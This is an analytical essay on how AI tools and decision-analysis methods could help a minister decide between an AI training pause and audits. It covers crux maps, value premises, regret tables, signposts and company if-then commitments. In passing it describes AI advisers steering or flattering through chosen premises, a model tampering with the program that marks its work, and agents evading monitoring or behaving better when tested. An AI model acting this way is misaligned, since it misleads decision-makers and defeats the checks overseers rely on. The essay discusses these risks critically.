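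Dai and colleagues tested how well language models find cruxes. They gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and asked for one crux per question that would have an answer within a 30-day window. A separate AI model estimated when each answer became known, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved around that time. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved. The measure is also noisy, because market prices can move for unrelated reasons. Still, the result is a good reason to check an AI's list of cruxes before accepting it.

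Other tools let people edit the map. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, present a system that takes arguments from documents and sorts their parts into six roles, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defined. In an argument for the pause, they could look like this:

- Claim: the government should order a pause.
- Grounds: AI agents have broken into outside computer systems.
- Warrant, the rule that makes the grounds relevant: agents that can do this now could cause a disaster later.
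- Backing, which supports the rule: studies of how agents behave without supervision.
- Qualifier: only for the most capable models.
- Rebuttal: training would move abroad.

The person can add, delete or reconnect any part of the working argument, mark it as confirmed, questioned or rejected, and set evidence aside to see whether the claim still holds without it. The language model can only propose changes, which take effect if the person accepts them. The person can also compare rival claims in a table of evidence, a method from intelligence analysis.

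In one demonstration, Vink and colleagues used GroundWork to compare the claims that the United States could and could not close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence fitted both claims. The analyst concluded that the answer depended on whether processing and manufacturing could grow fast enough, a question that a summary of the documents could easily have missed.

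The evidence that GroundWork helps people is thin. Vink and colleagues worked through three scenarios themselves and showed the system to four professionals in guided sessions of about an hour. They did not compare it with a chatbot or with working on paper. The four found the structure relevant to their work, but one of them, a consultant, worried about handing over the sorting of documents, calling it "my way of learning to understand those documents". If the consultant is right, a finished map could leave the minister with less strategic understanding than a rough one she drew herself. The system also has limited support for claims that hold only if something else does, and cruxes are often conditional in this way. For instance, whether a pause halves p matters only if p is high enough.

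*Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) describes a system that breaks a statement into a tree of smaller ones. AI agents research the smallest statements and score each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true. The system then combines the scores up the tree, using weights that a language model chooses. Users can change any score or statement, or add and remove branches, and the system recalculates only the affected parts.

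Suppose such a system estimated p like this:

p = 0.02 + 0.3 × (agents can evade monitoring) + 0.2 × (companies are slow to fix flaws)

If the two statements scored 0.5 and 0.3, p would be 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.23, which favours a pause. If the minister lowered the first score to 0.3, p would fall to 0.17, which favours audits. The answer changes when the first score is 0.4, so she would know to ask the experts on monitoring whether it should be above or below that.

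Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 736 events from prediction and financial markets. It raised the accuracy of a basic search agent from 53.9 to 65.6 per cent, and the best version reached 71.1 per cent. The test measured forecasts, so it doesn't show that people who edit a tree understand a decision better. Cheng and colleagues note that the method works best when the statements are independent, and that the language model can get the weights wrong.

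### How a map can mislead

Whoever draws the map chooses, through their assumptions, which questions appear on it as cruxes. The calculation on p, for example, left out any effect of audits on the risk. If audits cut p by a tenth, the expected loss with audits would fall from 22.5 to 20.25, below the 21.25 with a pause, and the minister should choose audits. Any cut above about 6 per cent would be enough. How well audits work is therefore a crux, but the simplifying assumption left it off the map. The figure of 100 for a disaster is also an assumption, and changing it would move the threshold for p.

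The map may also require more precision than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that ignorance is the main form of uncertainty about AI risk, and that probability isn't always the best way to express it. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Likewise, the minister may be able to say only that p is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.4. The even odds in her example were an extra assumption. If she gave 0.4 only one chance in ten, she would choose audits, and learning p would be worth 1 unit instead of 3.75. The threshold of 0.2 doesn't depend on those odds, so it is the more reliable part of the calculation.

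Real disagreements may also have no single crux. Suppose that a disaster requires five things to happen. One official puts each at 80 per cent, given the ones before it, and another puts each at 60. Their estimates of the probability of disaster are therefore 0.33 and 0.08, so the first wants a pause and the second wants audits. If the first adopted the second's estimate on any one question, his overall estimate would fall only to 0.25, and he would still want a pause. The second would have to adopt the first's estimates on four of the five before she changed her mind. Sabien allows for this when he mentions people who have "eight co-cruxes", of which any five would be enough. A map that highlights one of the five questions would mislead both officials.

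People can also disagree because of assumptions that a list of questions doesn't capture. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* suggests filling in another person's breakdown of a question with one's own probabilities. The minister could do this with maps from two advisers who disagree. If her probabilities lead to a pause on one map and to audits on the other, the advisers disagree about how a disaster would happen, and she should ask them about that.

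A long map can also hide a recommendation. An AI that favoured audits could list 40 questions, 30 of them about what a pause would cost, and the minister might conclude that pauses are full of problems. In the tree that estimated p, lowering one weight from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces p from 0.23 to 0.18 and changes the result from a pause to audits, even though every statement and score stays the same. Few readers would notice such a change in a tree with hundreds of branches.

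A short map is easier to check. For each question, the minister can ask the AI what it currently believes, which answer would change the choice, and what the choice would then be. If no plausible answer would change the choice, she can cross the question out. If the AI can't name an answer, to any of the questions, that would make it prefer a pause, its map amounts to a recommendation for audits.

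## Stating the value judgments behind advice

Two ministers can agree on the answer to every question in a map of cruxes and still choose differently, because they care about different things. In the pause decision, the value premises behind their choices include:

- Rare disasters: whether a small chance of catastrophe deserves more weight than a certain loss of the same average size.
- People not yet born: whether harm to future generations counts as much as harm to people alive now.
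- National advantage: how bad it would be if a rival country took the lead in AI.
- Liberty to build: whether stopping a company that has harmed nobody is wrong in itself, apart from the growth it costs.
- Who bears the error: whether harm to people who never agreed to a risk counts for more than losses to companies that chose to take one.

A person's views on rare disasters and future people mostly change the loss they assign to a disaster, which is 100 units in the example. Their views on national advantage and liberty mostly change the loss they assign to a pause, which is 10 units. Their views on who bears the harm from an error can change either number.

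### Switching points

Suppose that p, the chance of a disaster if training continues, is 0.225, the average of the minister's two estimates of 0.05 and 0.4. As before, a pause halves p, while audits cost nothing and leave p unchanged. If D is the loss from a disaster:

1. The expected loss with audits is 0.225 × D.
2. The expected loss with a pause is 10 + 0.1125 × D.
3. The pause is better when 0.1125 × D is more than 10, so when D is above about 89.

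| Weight on a disaster (D) | Expected loss with audits | Expected loss with a pause | Better choice | The pause is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.25 | 15.6 | Audit | 0.4 |
| 89 | 20 | 20 | Equal | 0.225 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 21.25 | Pause | 0.2 |
| 400 | 90 | 55 | Pause | 0.05 |

The better choice changes at a weight of 89, the switching point, so the minister only needs to know whether her weight is above or below it. At 100, the pause is better by just 1.25 units, so a small change in her values would reverse the advice. At 400, it is better by 35 units.

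The last column shows that her values also affect which facts are worth investigating. If she puts the harm of a disaster below 50 units, she should choose audits for any p between 0.05 and 0.4. If she puts it above 400, she should order the pause for any p in that range. In either case, learning p would not change her choice, so it would waste her 30 days.

The units can be anything, because only the ratio matters. The pause is better if a disaster is more than about nine times as bad as the pause, so she can ask whether she would accept nine pauses to avoid one disaster. Her answer depends on what "disaster" means, which could be a day without hospital computers or thousands of deaths.

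Small differences in values can change the choice. Suppose she puts the harm to people alive today at 50 units, and the harm to future generations at 350 if future people count as much as the living. If she ignores future people, she should choose audits, but if she gives them even an eighth of the weight of the living, she should choose the pause. Or suppose she puts the harm from a disaster at 100 units but also thinks a pause would give a rival country a lead, which she counts as a loss of 2 units. The expected loss with a pause then rises to 23.25, so audits are better.

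A minister who is especially worried about rare disasters may not want to use averages. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". If D is 100 and p is either 0.05 or 0.4, the worst case is p = 0.4, where the expected loss is 40 with audits and 30 with a pause. Under the rule she would choose the pause, however unlikely she thinks 0.4 is. But if the worst case is that the disaster happens, she loses 100 with audits and 110 with a pause, so under the same rule she would choose audits. An AI that says it has "taken a cautious approach" should therefore say which worst case it used.

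Some values can't be expressed as weights. A minister who thinks the state must never stop a lawful business because of a merely possible harm has no switching point. An AI adviser should state such a rule openly instead of representing it as a very large weight.

### Whether an AI can give only the facts

The minister could try to make all the value judgments herself by asking the AI for "only the facts". Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether even scientists can provide facts without making value judgments. Their debate is about inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

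Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

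If Rudner is right, an AI that tells the minister "there is no established evidence that agents can evade monitoring" has made a value judgment. Suppose the evidence makes evasion 70 per cent likely, but the AI calls a claim established only when it is at least 95 per cent likely. If better monitoring costs 2 units and would prevent a loss of 20 from evasion, she should pay for it whenever the chance of evasion is above 10 per cent. The statement is true by the AI's standard, but it could lead her to do nothing.

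Jeffrey replies that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Someone might be sure enough of a polio vaccine's safety to give it to a pet monkey but not to a child, so a single verdict can't be right for both the vet and the doctor. But each can apply their own standard to the same probability. An AI that followed Jeffrey would report a probability, such as 70 per cent, and leave the minister to decide whether that is high enough to act on.

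Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70 per cent. Jeffrey responds that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counts Rudner's objection among the difficulties that "may be fatal" to his view. Another of these difficulties is that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. This is a serious problem for the minister, whose figure of 0.225 depends on an assumption of even odds.

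The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks values enter research long before scientists reach a conclusion. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and other work, she argues that scientists are responsible for the consequences of their mistakes. One of her main examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether harm begins only above some dose or rises from the smallest exposure. Overstating the danger may lead regulators to shut down useful industries, while understating it leaves the public exposed.

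An AI estimating p makes similar choices, such as whether a failed break-in counts as an incident and whether incidents with older models are relevant. Douglas's argument implies that it should consider the harm from setting p too high or too low. But if it does so without telling the minister, it decides for her how cautious to be.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) accepts much of this reasoning but says it assumes that scientists must give unqualified answers. They can instead report a range, say that something is possible or unlikely, or make a finding conditional on an assumption. An AI could tell the minister that p is between 0.05 and 0.4, and that at 0.225 the pause is better if she weights a disaster above 89. The second statement mentions a value without endorsing it. Betz points out that Douglas herself recommends making findings conditional on stated values.

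Douglas objects that even a statement of uncertainty involves a judgment that it is accurate enough, and that this judgment is moral because errors have consequences. Betz thinks scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and regards any remaining doubts as unreasonable scepticism. A reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the climate panel he uses as his model still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also concludes that science advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate results. For example, if an official scale reserves "very likely" for chances above 90 per cent, an adviser who isn't sure whether the chance is 88 or 92 has to decide which mistake would be worse.

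Betz's approach is the most useful of these for a minister, even if his critics are right that it doesn't remove every value judgment. Its main weakness in AI governance is that claims beyond reasonable doubt may be too vague to use. If the AI can say only that p is between 0.01 and 0.6, the switching point for D could be anywhere from 33 to 2,000. The minister will want a narrower range, and whoever narrows it has to choose which errors to risk. She can ask for both the wide and the narrow range, and why they differ.

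### The climate panel's rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired its working group on limiting climate change, drew on the group's experience in a talk with two colleagues about how to do this, Edenhofer, Kowarsch and Flachsland (2014), in *Cartography of policy paths*. A later article, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, compares three models of expert advice:

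- Technocratic: experts choose both the aims and the means.
- Decisionist: politicians choose the aims, and experts find the means.
- Pragmatic: experts, politicians and the public discuss both.

A minister who tells an AI "we want to avoid a disaster and keep our lead, so find the cheapest way" is following the decisionist model, which is meant to leave the value judgments to her. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that aims and means can't be separated like this. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest means include large amounts of bioenergy. Growing the crops may push up food prices, so the government may have to add food security to its aims, and perhaps reconsider the 2°C limit. In the same way, if a pause in AI training moved the work to countries with no inspectors, the minister might realise that being able to see what companies are training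 matters to her too.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose that experts act as mapmakers, much like Pielke's honest broker. The experts would set out several pathways, each with its aims, means, side effects and disputed assumptions, and revisit the aims once the side effects were clear. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say the IPCC working group already does this to some extent. It explored what different levels of ambition would involve without recommending a temperature goal, and its report included a chapter on ethics.

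Edenhofer and Kowarsch think stating values is necessary but not enough. A minister who reads "this advice gives priority to national advantage" still doesn't know how each option would affect that advantage.

They give examples of partial use but report no test of whether such maps improve decisions. They admit that the work is slow and that mapmakers must leave out most of the possible pathways, which can introduce bias. They propose involving politicians and other affected people in the selection. An AI could draft a map in minutes, but officials would have to organise that involvement. The AI would also lack the mandate from governments that helps the panel's reports gain acceptance. For the minister's 30 days, a reasonable compromise might be for the AI to draft the pathways and for a company, a safety group and a patients' group to say which ones are missing.

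### Lists of aims written by AI

The minister has to list her aims before she can weigh them. Decision analysts, who help organisations think through difficult choices, distinguish fundamental objectives, which people care about for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve something else. Saving lives is a fundamental objective, and responding quickly to incidents is a means to it.

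*ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) tested how well a language model writes such lists. The researchers chose six decisions for which analysts had already published carefully developed objectives, including how to evacuate large buildings and how to plan cybersecurity. For each decision, they prompted GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, with a simple request and a detailed one, then rated the 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. At least one author of each original paper reviewed the ratings.

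The individual objectives were mostly sensible, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists were poor as sets, with median scores of 2 for conciseness, 2.75 for completeness and 3 for avoiding double-counting. Eleven of the 12 lists had 20 items, yet both lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers. The detailed request ruled out means objectives, but the model mostly included them anyway.

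Double-counting can change a decision. Suppose the minister thinks a disaster deserves 50 units, which favours audits when p is 0.225. An AI then gives her a list with separate entries for preventing disasters, containing incidents quickly and limiting damage to hospitals, and she assigns 50 units to each. The disaster now counts for 150, and the pause looks better, although her values haven't changed.

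Simon and Siebert did not score the published lists on the same scale, so their study shows that the AI's lists had faults but not how much worse they were than the experts'. The model they tested is also old, though they report that their main findings held for the other models they tried, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ralph Keeney, whose method they used, thought the two evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create" but not fit for a proper analysis.

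In two of the cases, Simon and Siebert got better lists by giving the model techniques for identifying objectives and a critique of its first attempt. The lists shrank to six items, and the scores for avoiding double-counting rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. But writing the critique took expertise that a minister may not have. Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list first, so that the AI's doesn't anchor them, then merge the two by hand. The minister can ask why each item matters and remove it if the answer is another item on the list.

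### Premises chosen to flatter or steer

An AI can state its value premises and still choose them to please the reader. If it knows a minister's politics, it might begin "Assuming that you put innovation and national strength first" and recommend audits, then start from a different assumption for a rival politician and recommend a pause. Both would get advice that seemed candid about its values and confirmed what they already thought.

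Premises can also look neutral while deciding the outcome. "A moderate weight of 85 for a disaster" sounds reasonable, but it is just below the switching point of 89. A reader who doesn't know the switching point can't see that choosing 85 decided the outcome. An adviser can also move the switching point by changing a factual assumption. If audits cut p by a tenth, it rises from 89 to 111.

A conversation about values can change them too. In an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people considered a dilemma between personal advancement and commitments to someone close. Some discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to act as a thinking partner, while others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The conversations temporarily shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. A private dilemma is very different from a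 decision about a training pause, but a minister could make her decision before a similar shift wore off.

These are reasons to check stated premises, but hiding them would be worse, because nobody can challenge a premise they haven't seen. If the AI's advice states the weight it gives to a disaster, parliament can argue about that weight, which matters if the public has a claim to set such values. The minister can write down her own weights in advance, as she did with her estimate of p, and ask for the switching point before she sees any weight the AI proposes. She can also have two officials ask the same question in separate conversations, one posing as a supporter of the AI industry and the other as a critic. If the premises differ between the two conversations, the AI is probably fitting them to the person asking.

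## Scenarios, conditional plans and warning signs

An AI that advises the minister to "order the pause if a disaster would be more than nine times as bad" makes its advice conditional on her values. It can also make the advice conditional on events, so that she doesn't have to guess today how dangerous AI agents will be next year. Four kinds of statement about the future are easy to confuse:

- A forecast gives the chance of an event: "There is a 30 per cent chance that AI agents will disable a hospital's computers this year."
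- A scenario describes one possible future in detail, whether or not it is likely. Agents disable a hospital's computers, the staff go back to paper, and the company blames a contractor.
- A conditional recommendation ties an action to a condition: "If agents can evade monitoring, order a pause."
- A signpost is something to watch, such as the number of break-ins that auditors report each quarter. Its trigger is the level at which the minister acts, such as two.

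A detailed scenario is less likely to come true than a vague one. If a story has ten independent details, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is 35 per cent. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thinks working through a specific story is still valuable, even if the story is unlikely.

### Planning from assumptions

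RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose planners had been extending current trends into a most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan. If the minister's plan is to rely on audits, their five steps might go like this:

1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would change the plan. Audits assume that auditors can recognise a dangerous model.
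2. Ask what could plausibly break each assumption within the planning period. A model might behave better whenever it detects a test.
3. Define signposts. One would be auditors missing a fault that the regulator had planted.
4. Choose shaping actions, which try to stop the assumption from failing, such as paying for better tests.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as drafting a pause order now.

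The second step is to consider what could happen rather than predict what will. The Army once assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed, including an invasion of Europe and a request from the Europeans to leave. It failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible way.

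A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. The Army also assumed that it would remain the main keeper of global stability, and its planners looked for a sign that the United Nations was taking over that role. They found no single event that would settle the question, because the UN could step into one conflict, or even three out of four, without replacing the United States. One break-in by an AI agent would be similarly hard to interpret.

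### Regret across many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts first list the options, the goals and the uncertainties. They then use a computer model to calculate how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions that separate the futures where an option fails from those where it succeeds. Finally, they use those conditions to design a better option and test it in the same way.

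They often compare options by regret:

regret of an option in a future = loss with that option − loss with the best option in that future

Three futures are enough to show the method. In the first, p, the chance of a disaster if training continues, is 0.05. In the other two it is 0.4. A disaster is a loss of 100 units, and a pause adds a loss of 10 and halves p, as before. This time, audits add a loss of 3 in every future but halve p only in the first two. Pledges add no loss and don't change p. The table gives the expected loss, with the regret in brackets.

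| Option | Low risk | High risk, audits work | High risk, audits fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 12.5 (7.5) | 30 (7) | 30 (0) | 7.5 |
| Audit | 5.5 (0.5) | 23 (0) | 43 (13) | 13 |
| Pledge | 5 (0) | 40 (17) | 40 (10) | 17 |
| Audit first, pause if auditors fail a test | 5.5 (0.5) | 23 (0) | 34 (4) | 4 |

If the minister has to choose one of the first three options, the best choice depends on how she compares their regrets. The pause has the smallest maximum regret, but audits have a regret below 5 in two of the three futures, and the pause in only one. Choosing between these two ways of comparing is a value judgment about how much the worst case should count, so an AI that reports only "the most robust option" has made that judgment for her.

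The last row is a conditional plan. She starts with audits, has the regulator plant a fault, and orders the pause if the auditors miss it. In the third future, the plan adds 3 units for the audits and, in this example, 1 for the delay to the 30 for the pause. Its largest regret is 4, less than for any other row in the table. But if the test wrongly passed failing auditors more than about four times in ten, the plan's average regret in the third future would be above 7.5, the largest regret from ordering the pause now.

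A real analysis would cover far more futures. An early study by Lempert's group compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. Combining the two policies was robust on two measures, its largest regret and the number of futures in which its regret was low. Nobody has a tested model of AI training pauses, so the minister can use her table to compare her assumptions but not to check whether they are true.

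### How early a warning has to come

The third method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, comes from Dutch water management. Planners define success, then find the current policy's tipping point, meaning the conditions under which it would no longer succeed. They do the same for alternative policies and draw the possible sequences, often in a diagram like a metro map. Then they choose the first steps, keep later options open, and decide what to monitor.

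Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, explain how to time the warning. Planners start from the tipping point and subtract the time needed to prepare the next policy. This gives the latest date for a decision, and the signal should arrive before then.

Suppose the minister thinks audits will stop working once AI agents can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. If preparing a pause takes eight months and the length of task that agents can do doubles every four months, she has to decide two doublings earlier, when agents can do 10-hour tasks. If the length doubles every three months, she has to decide when they can do tasks of about 6 hours. The trigger therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI is improving, even though the method is meant to reduce the need for forecasts.

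Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by five tests:

- Measurable: somebody can observe it.
- Timely: it leaves enough time to prepare and act.
- Reliable: it gives few false alarms and misses few real changes.
- Convincing: the people who have to act believe it.
- Institutionally connected: it fits the way the responsible organisation makes decisions.

Early warning signs can be less convincing than later ones. Global sea level gives an earlier signal than flood damage, but officials may find flood damage more convincing. In AI, test scores tend to come early and are easy to dispute. A disabled hospital would convince almost anyone, but it would come too late as a warning.

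### AI 2027 as a yardstick

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional company automates its own coding and research, and AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland said they were "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

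A scenario with dates and numbers can provide signposts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, estimating how fast reality is moving compared with the story, and adjusting the rest of the forecast to match. It found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025, while most qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

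If that pace continued, the jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved this estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The group deserves credit for publishing a scenario specific enough to be proved wrong. But it graded its own predictions, and the 65 per cent depends on several choices it made in doing so. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but the group preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. One important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can do, grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with one trajectory, and at 0.66 times when compared with the trajectory the group first published, which contained an error.

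The grading covers only 2025, and the results for 2026 may differ. The scenario puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by 2026. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion.

The scenario also includes claims that a grader can't check. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can score the scenario's claims about alignment the way they can score revenue. A minister who watched only the gradable signposts could conclude that events were on track with the scenario without learning anything about the risk she cares about most.

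### What scenarios do to the people who read them

Some evidence suggests that scenarios change how people choose. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that worked across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how cautious they should be.

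Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied transport experts assessing real projects, such as highways and ports, for American planning agencies. Each expert judged the projects, spent a morning working through one assigned scenario, and later heard how the projects fared in the other scenarios. In two workshops, 55 and 70 per cent of the judgments changed, but average confidence didn't. Experts came to favour a project more if it did well in their assigned scenario and less if it did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they preferred more flexible options.

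The workshops had no control group, so discussion alone could have caused some of the change. Still, if specialists' views shift towards whichever scenario they have just spent a morning on, a minister's probably will too. If an AI writes her a single vivid scenario of a failed pause, that could steer her as effectively as a recommendation. She should ask for several scenarios of equal length, including one in which the AI's preferred option fails.

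AI could make such requests easier to meet. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a tool for automated scenario planning. The user enters a situation and a proposed action. Language models play the main actors, and another model, the "game master", judges what their decisions lead to. The system repeats this hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments changed the result. The user can change the action and run the simulation again.

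Forethought thinks that a basic version of these simulations is already feasible and could help people consider more possibilities. It acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Researchers can test the method on past events, but a bias in the game master would affect every run. Suppose a pause fails in 400 of 500 runs because companies move abroad. That 80 per cent may reflect a single assumption built into the simulation, even though it looks like a forecast. A minister would learn more by asking what would have to be true for companies to stay, and then checking that against evidence from outside the simulation.

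### If-then commitments and their indicators

AI companies have written conditional plans, called if-then commitments, into their safety policies. A company promises that if its models can do X, it will have safeguard Y before going further. This requires an indicator that the models can do X, and three indicators from 2026 show how hard it is to find a good one.

The first indicator is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. In May 2026, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If events keep to AI 2027's pace, the AI Futures Project expects a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, using the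 stricter standard of 80 per cent success. METR's current tasks can't show whether this has happened.

Horizons also depend on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 ten-hour tasks, completes 45 honestly, and passes another 10 by tampering with the program that marks its work. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below ten hours, and 55 per cent if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above ten hours. If testers exclude the ten tasks it cheated on, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is ten hours. Whether a trigger set at ten hours is met would therefore depend on a scoring rule that the minister may not know about.

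Anthropic's test of whether AI has sustained a twofold speed-up in AI progress relies on an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR in which developers took longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, and a later Anthropic survey in which the median member of its technical staff reported a twofold speed-up in coding. Even if coding speed really doubled, research would speed up by less. If coding takes 40 per cent of the time on a project and becomes twice as fast, the whole project takes 80 per cent as long, which is a 1.25-fold speed-up.

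The company also does much of the measuring. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The figure may be accurate, but a company that would have to slow down after crossing a threshold shouldn't be the only one checking whether it has crossed it.

The third indicator is the Critical level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether its model met it, and chose what to do next. It had reasons to decide otherwise, so the announcement counts in its favour. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February. A government that started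 work on a law then would have had about seven months before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

### Whether anyone acts on a trigger

The trigger led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards on Astra. Reuters reported in August that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. But OpenAI still began releasing a restricted version two days after confirming the Critical level.

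Another commitment, Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, changed before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This second condition is hard for outsiders to measure.

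One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Revising a plan when its assumptions fail is also sensible, and Haasnoot and colleagues expect signposts and their triggers to change as people learn more. But the company itself decided that the promise meant to restrain it needed revising. Changing a legal trigger would at least require a public vote.

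The 2026 pauses are weak evidence for triggers because, as far as news reports show, neither OpenAI in September nor Anthropic in November paused in response to a threshold it had published in advance.

Older examples are not much more encouraging. Experts working for the Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences, warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating. Haasnoot and colleagues report that the warnings led to more research but had not yet sped up or changed the plan. That may have been the right response to an uncertain signal.

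Dewar and colleagues retell a well-known success at the oil company Shell. In the 1980s its planners worried that better relations with the Soviet Union would bring cheap Soviet gas to Europe. They identified possible reformers to watch, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan, before Gorbachev made Agenbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985. The planners had worked out how to respond, but Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell carried out the plan.

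*Looking back on looking forward*, a review by the European Environment Agency, lists reasons why even well-made scenarios fail to influence policy. They may contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter, or have no firm place in the organisation that should use them. The review also notes a shortage of research. Nobody seems to have tested whether ministers act on AI triggers, so the minister should assume that a trigger without a deadline and a named official will be easy to ignore.

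### Who chooses the trigger

Conditional advice leaves the minister to judge whether the condition holds, but much of the judgment is in the choice of trigger, which the advice has already made.

In the earlier comparison, audits cost nothing and change nothing, and the pause is better when p is above 0.2. Suppose the minister thinks there is a one in four chance that p is 0.4 and a three in four chance that it is 0.05. Her average is about 0.14, so she starts with audits. She also thinks auditors would have a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious breach in any quarter if p is 0.4, and a 20 per cent chance if it is 0.05.

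| Evidence so far | Chance that the risk is high | Average p | Choice if a disaster is a loss of 100 | Choice if it is a loss of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits yet | 25% | 0.14 | Audit | Audit |
| One quarter with a breach | 50% | 0.225 | Pause | Audit |
| Two quarters with a breach | 75% | 0.31 | Pause | Pause |

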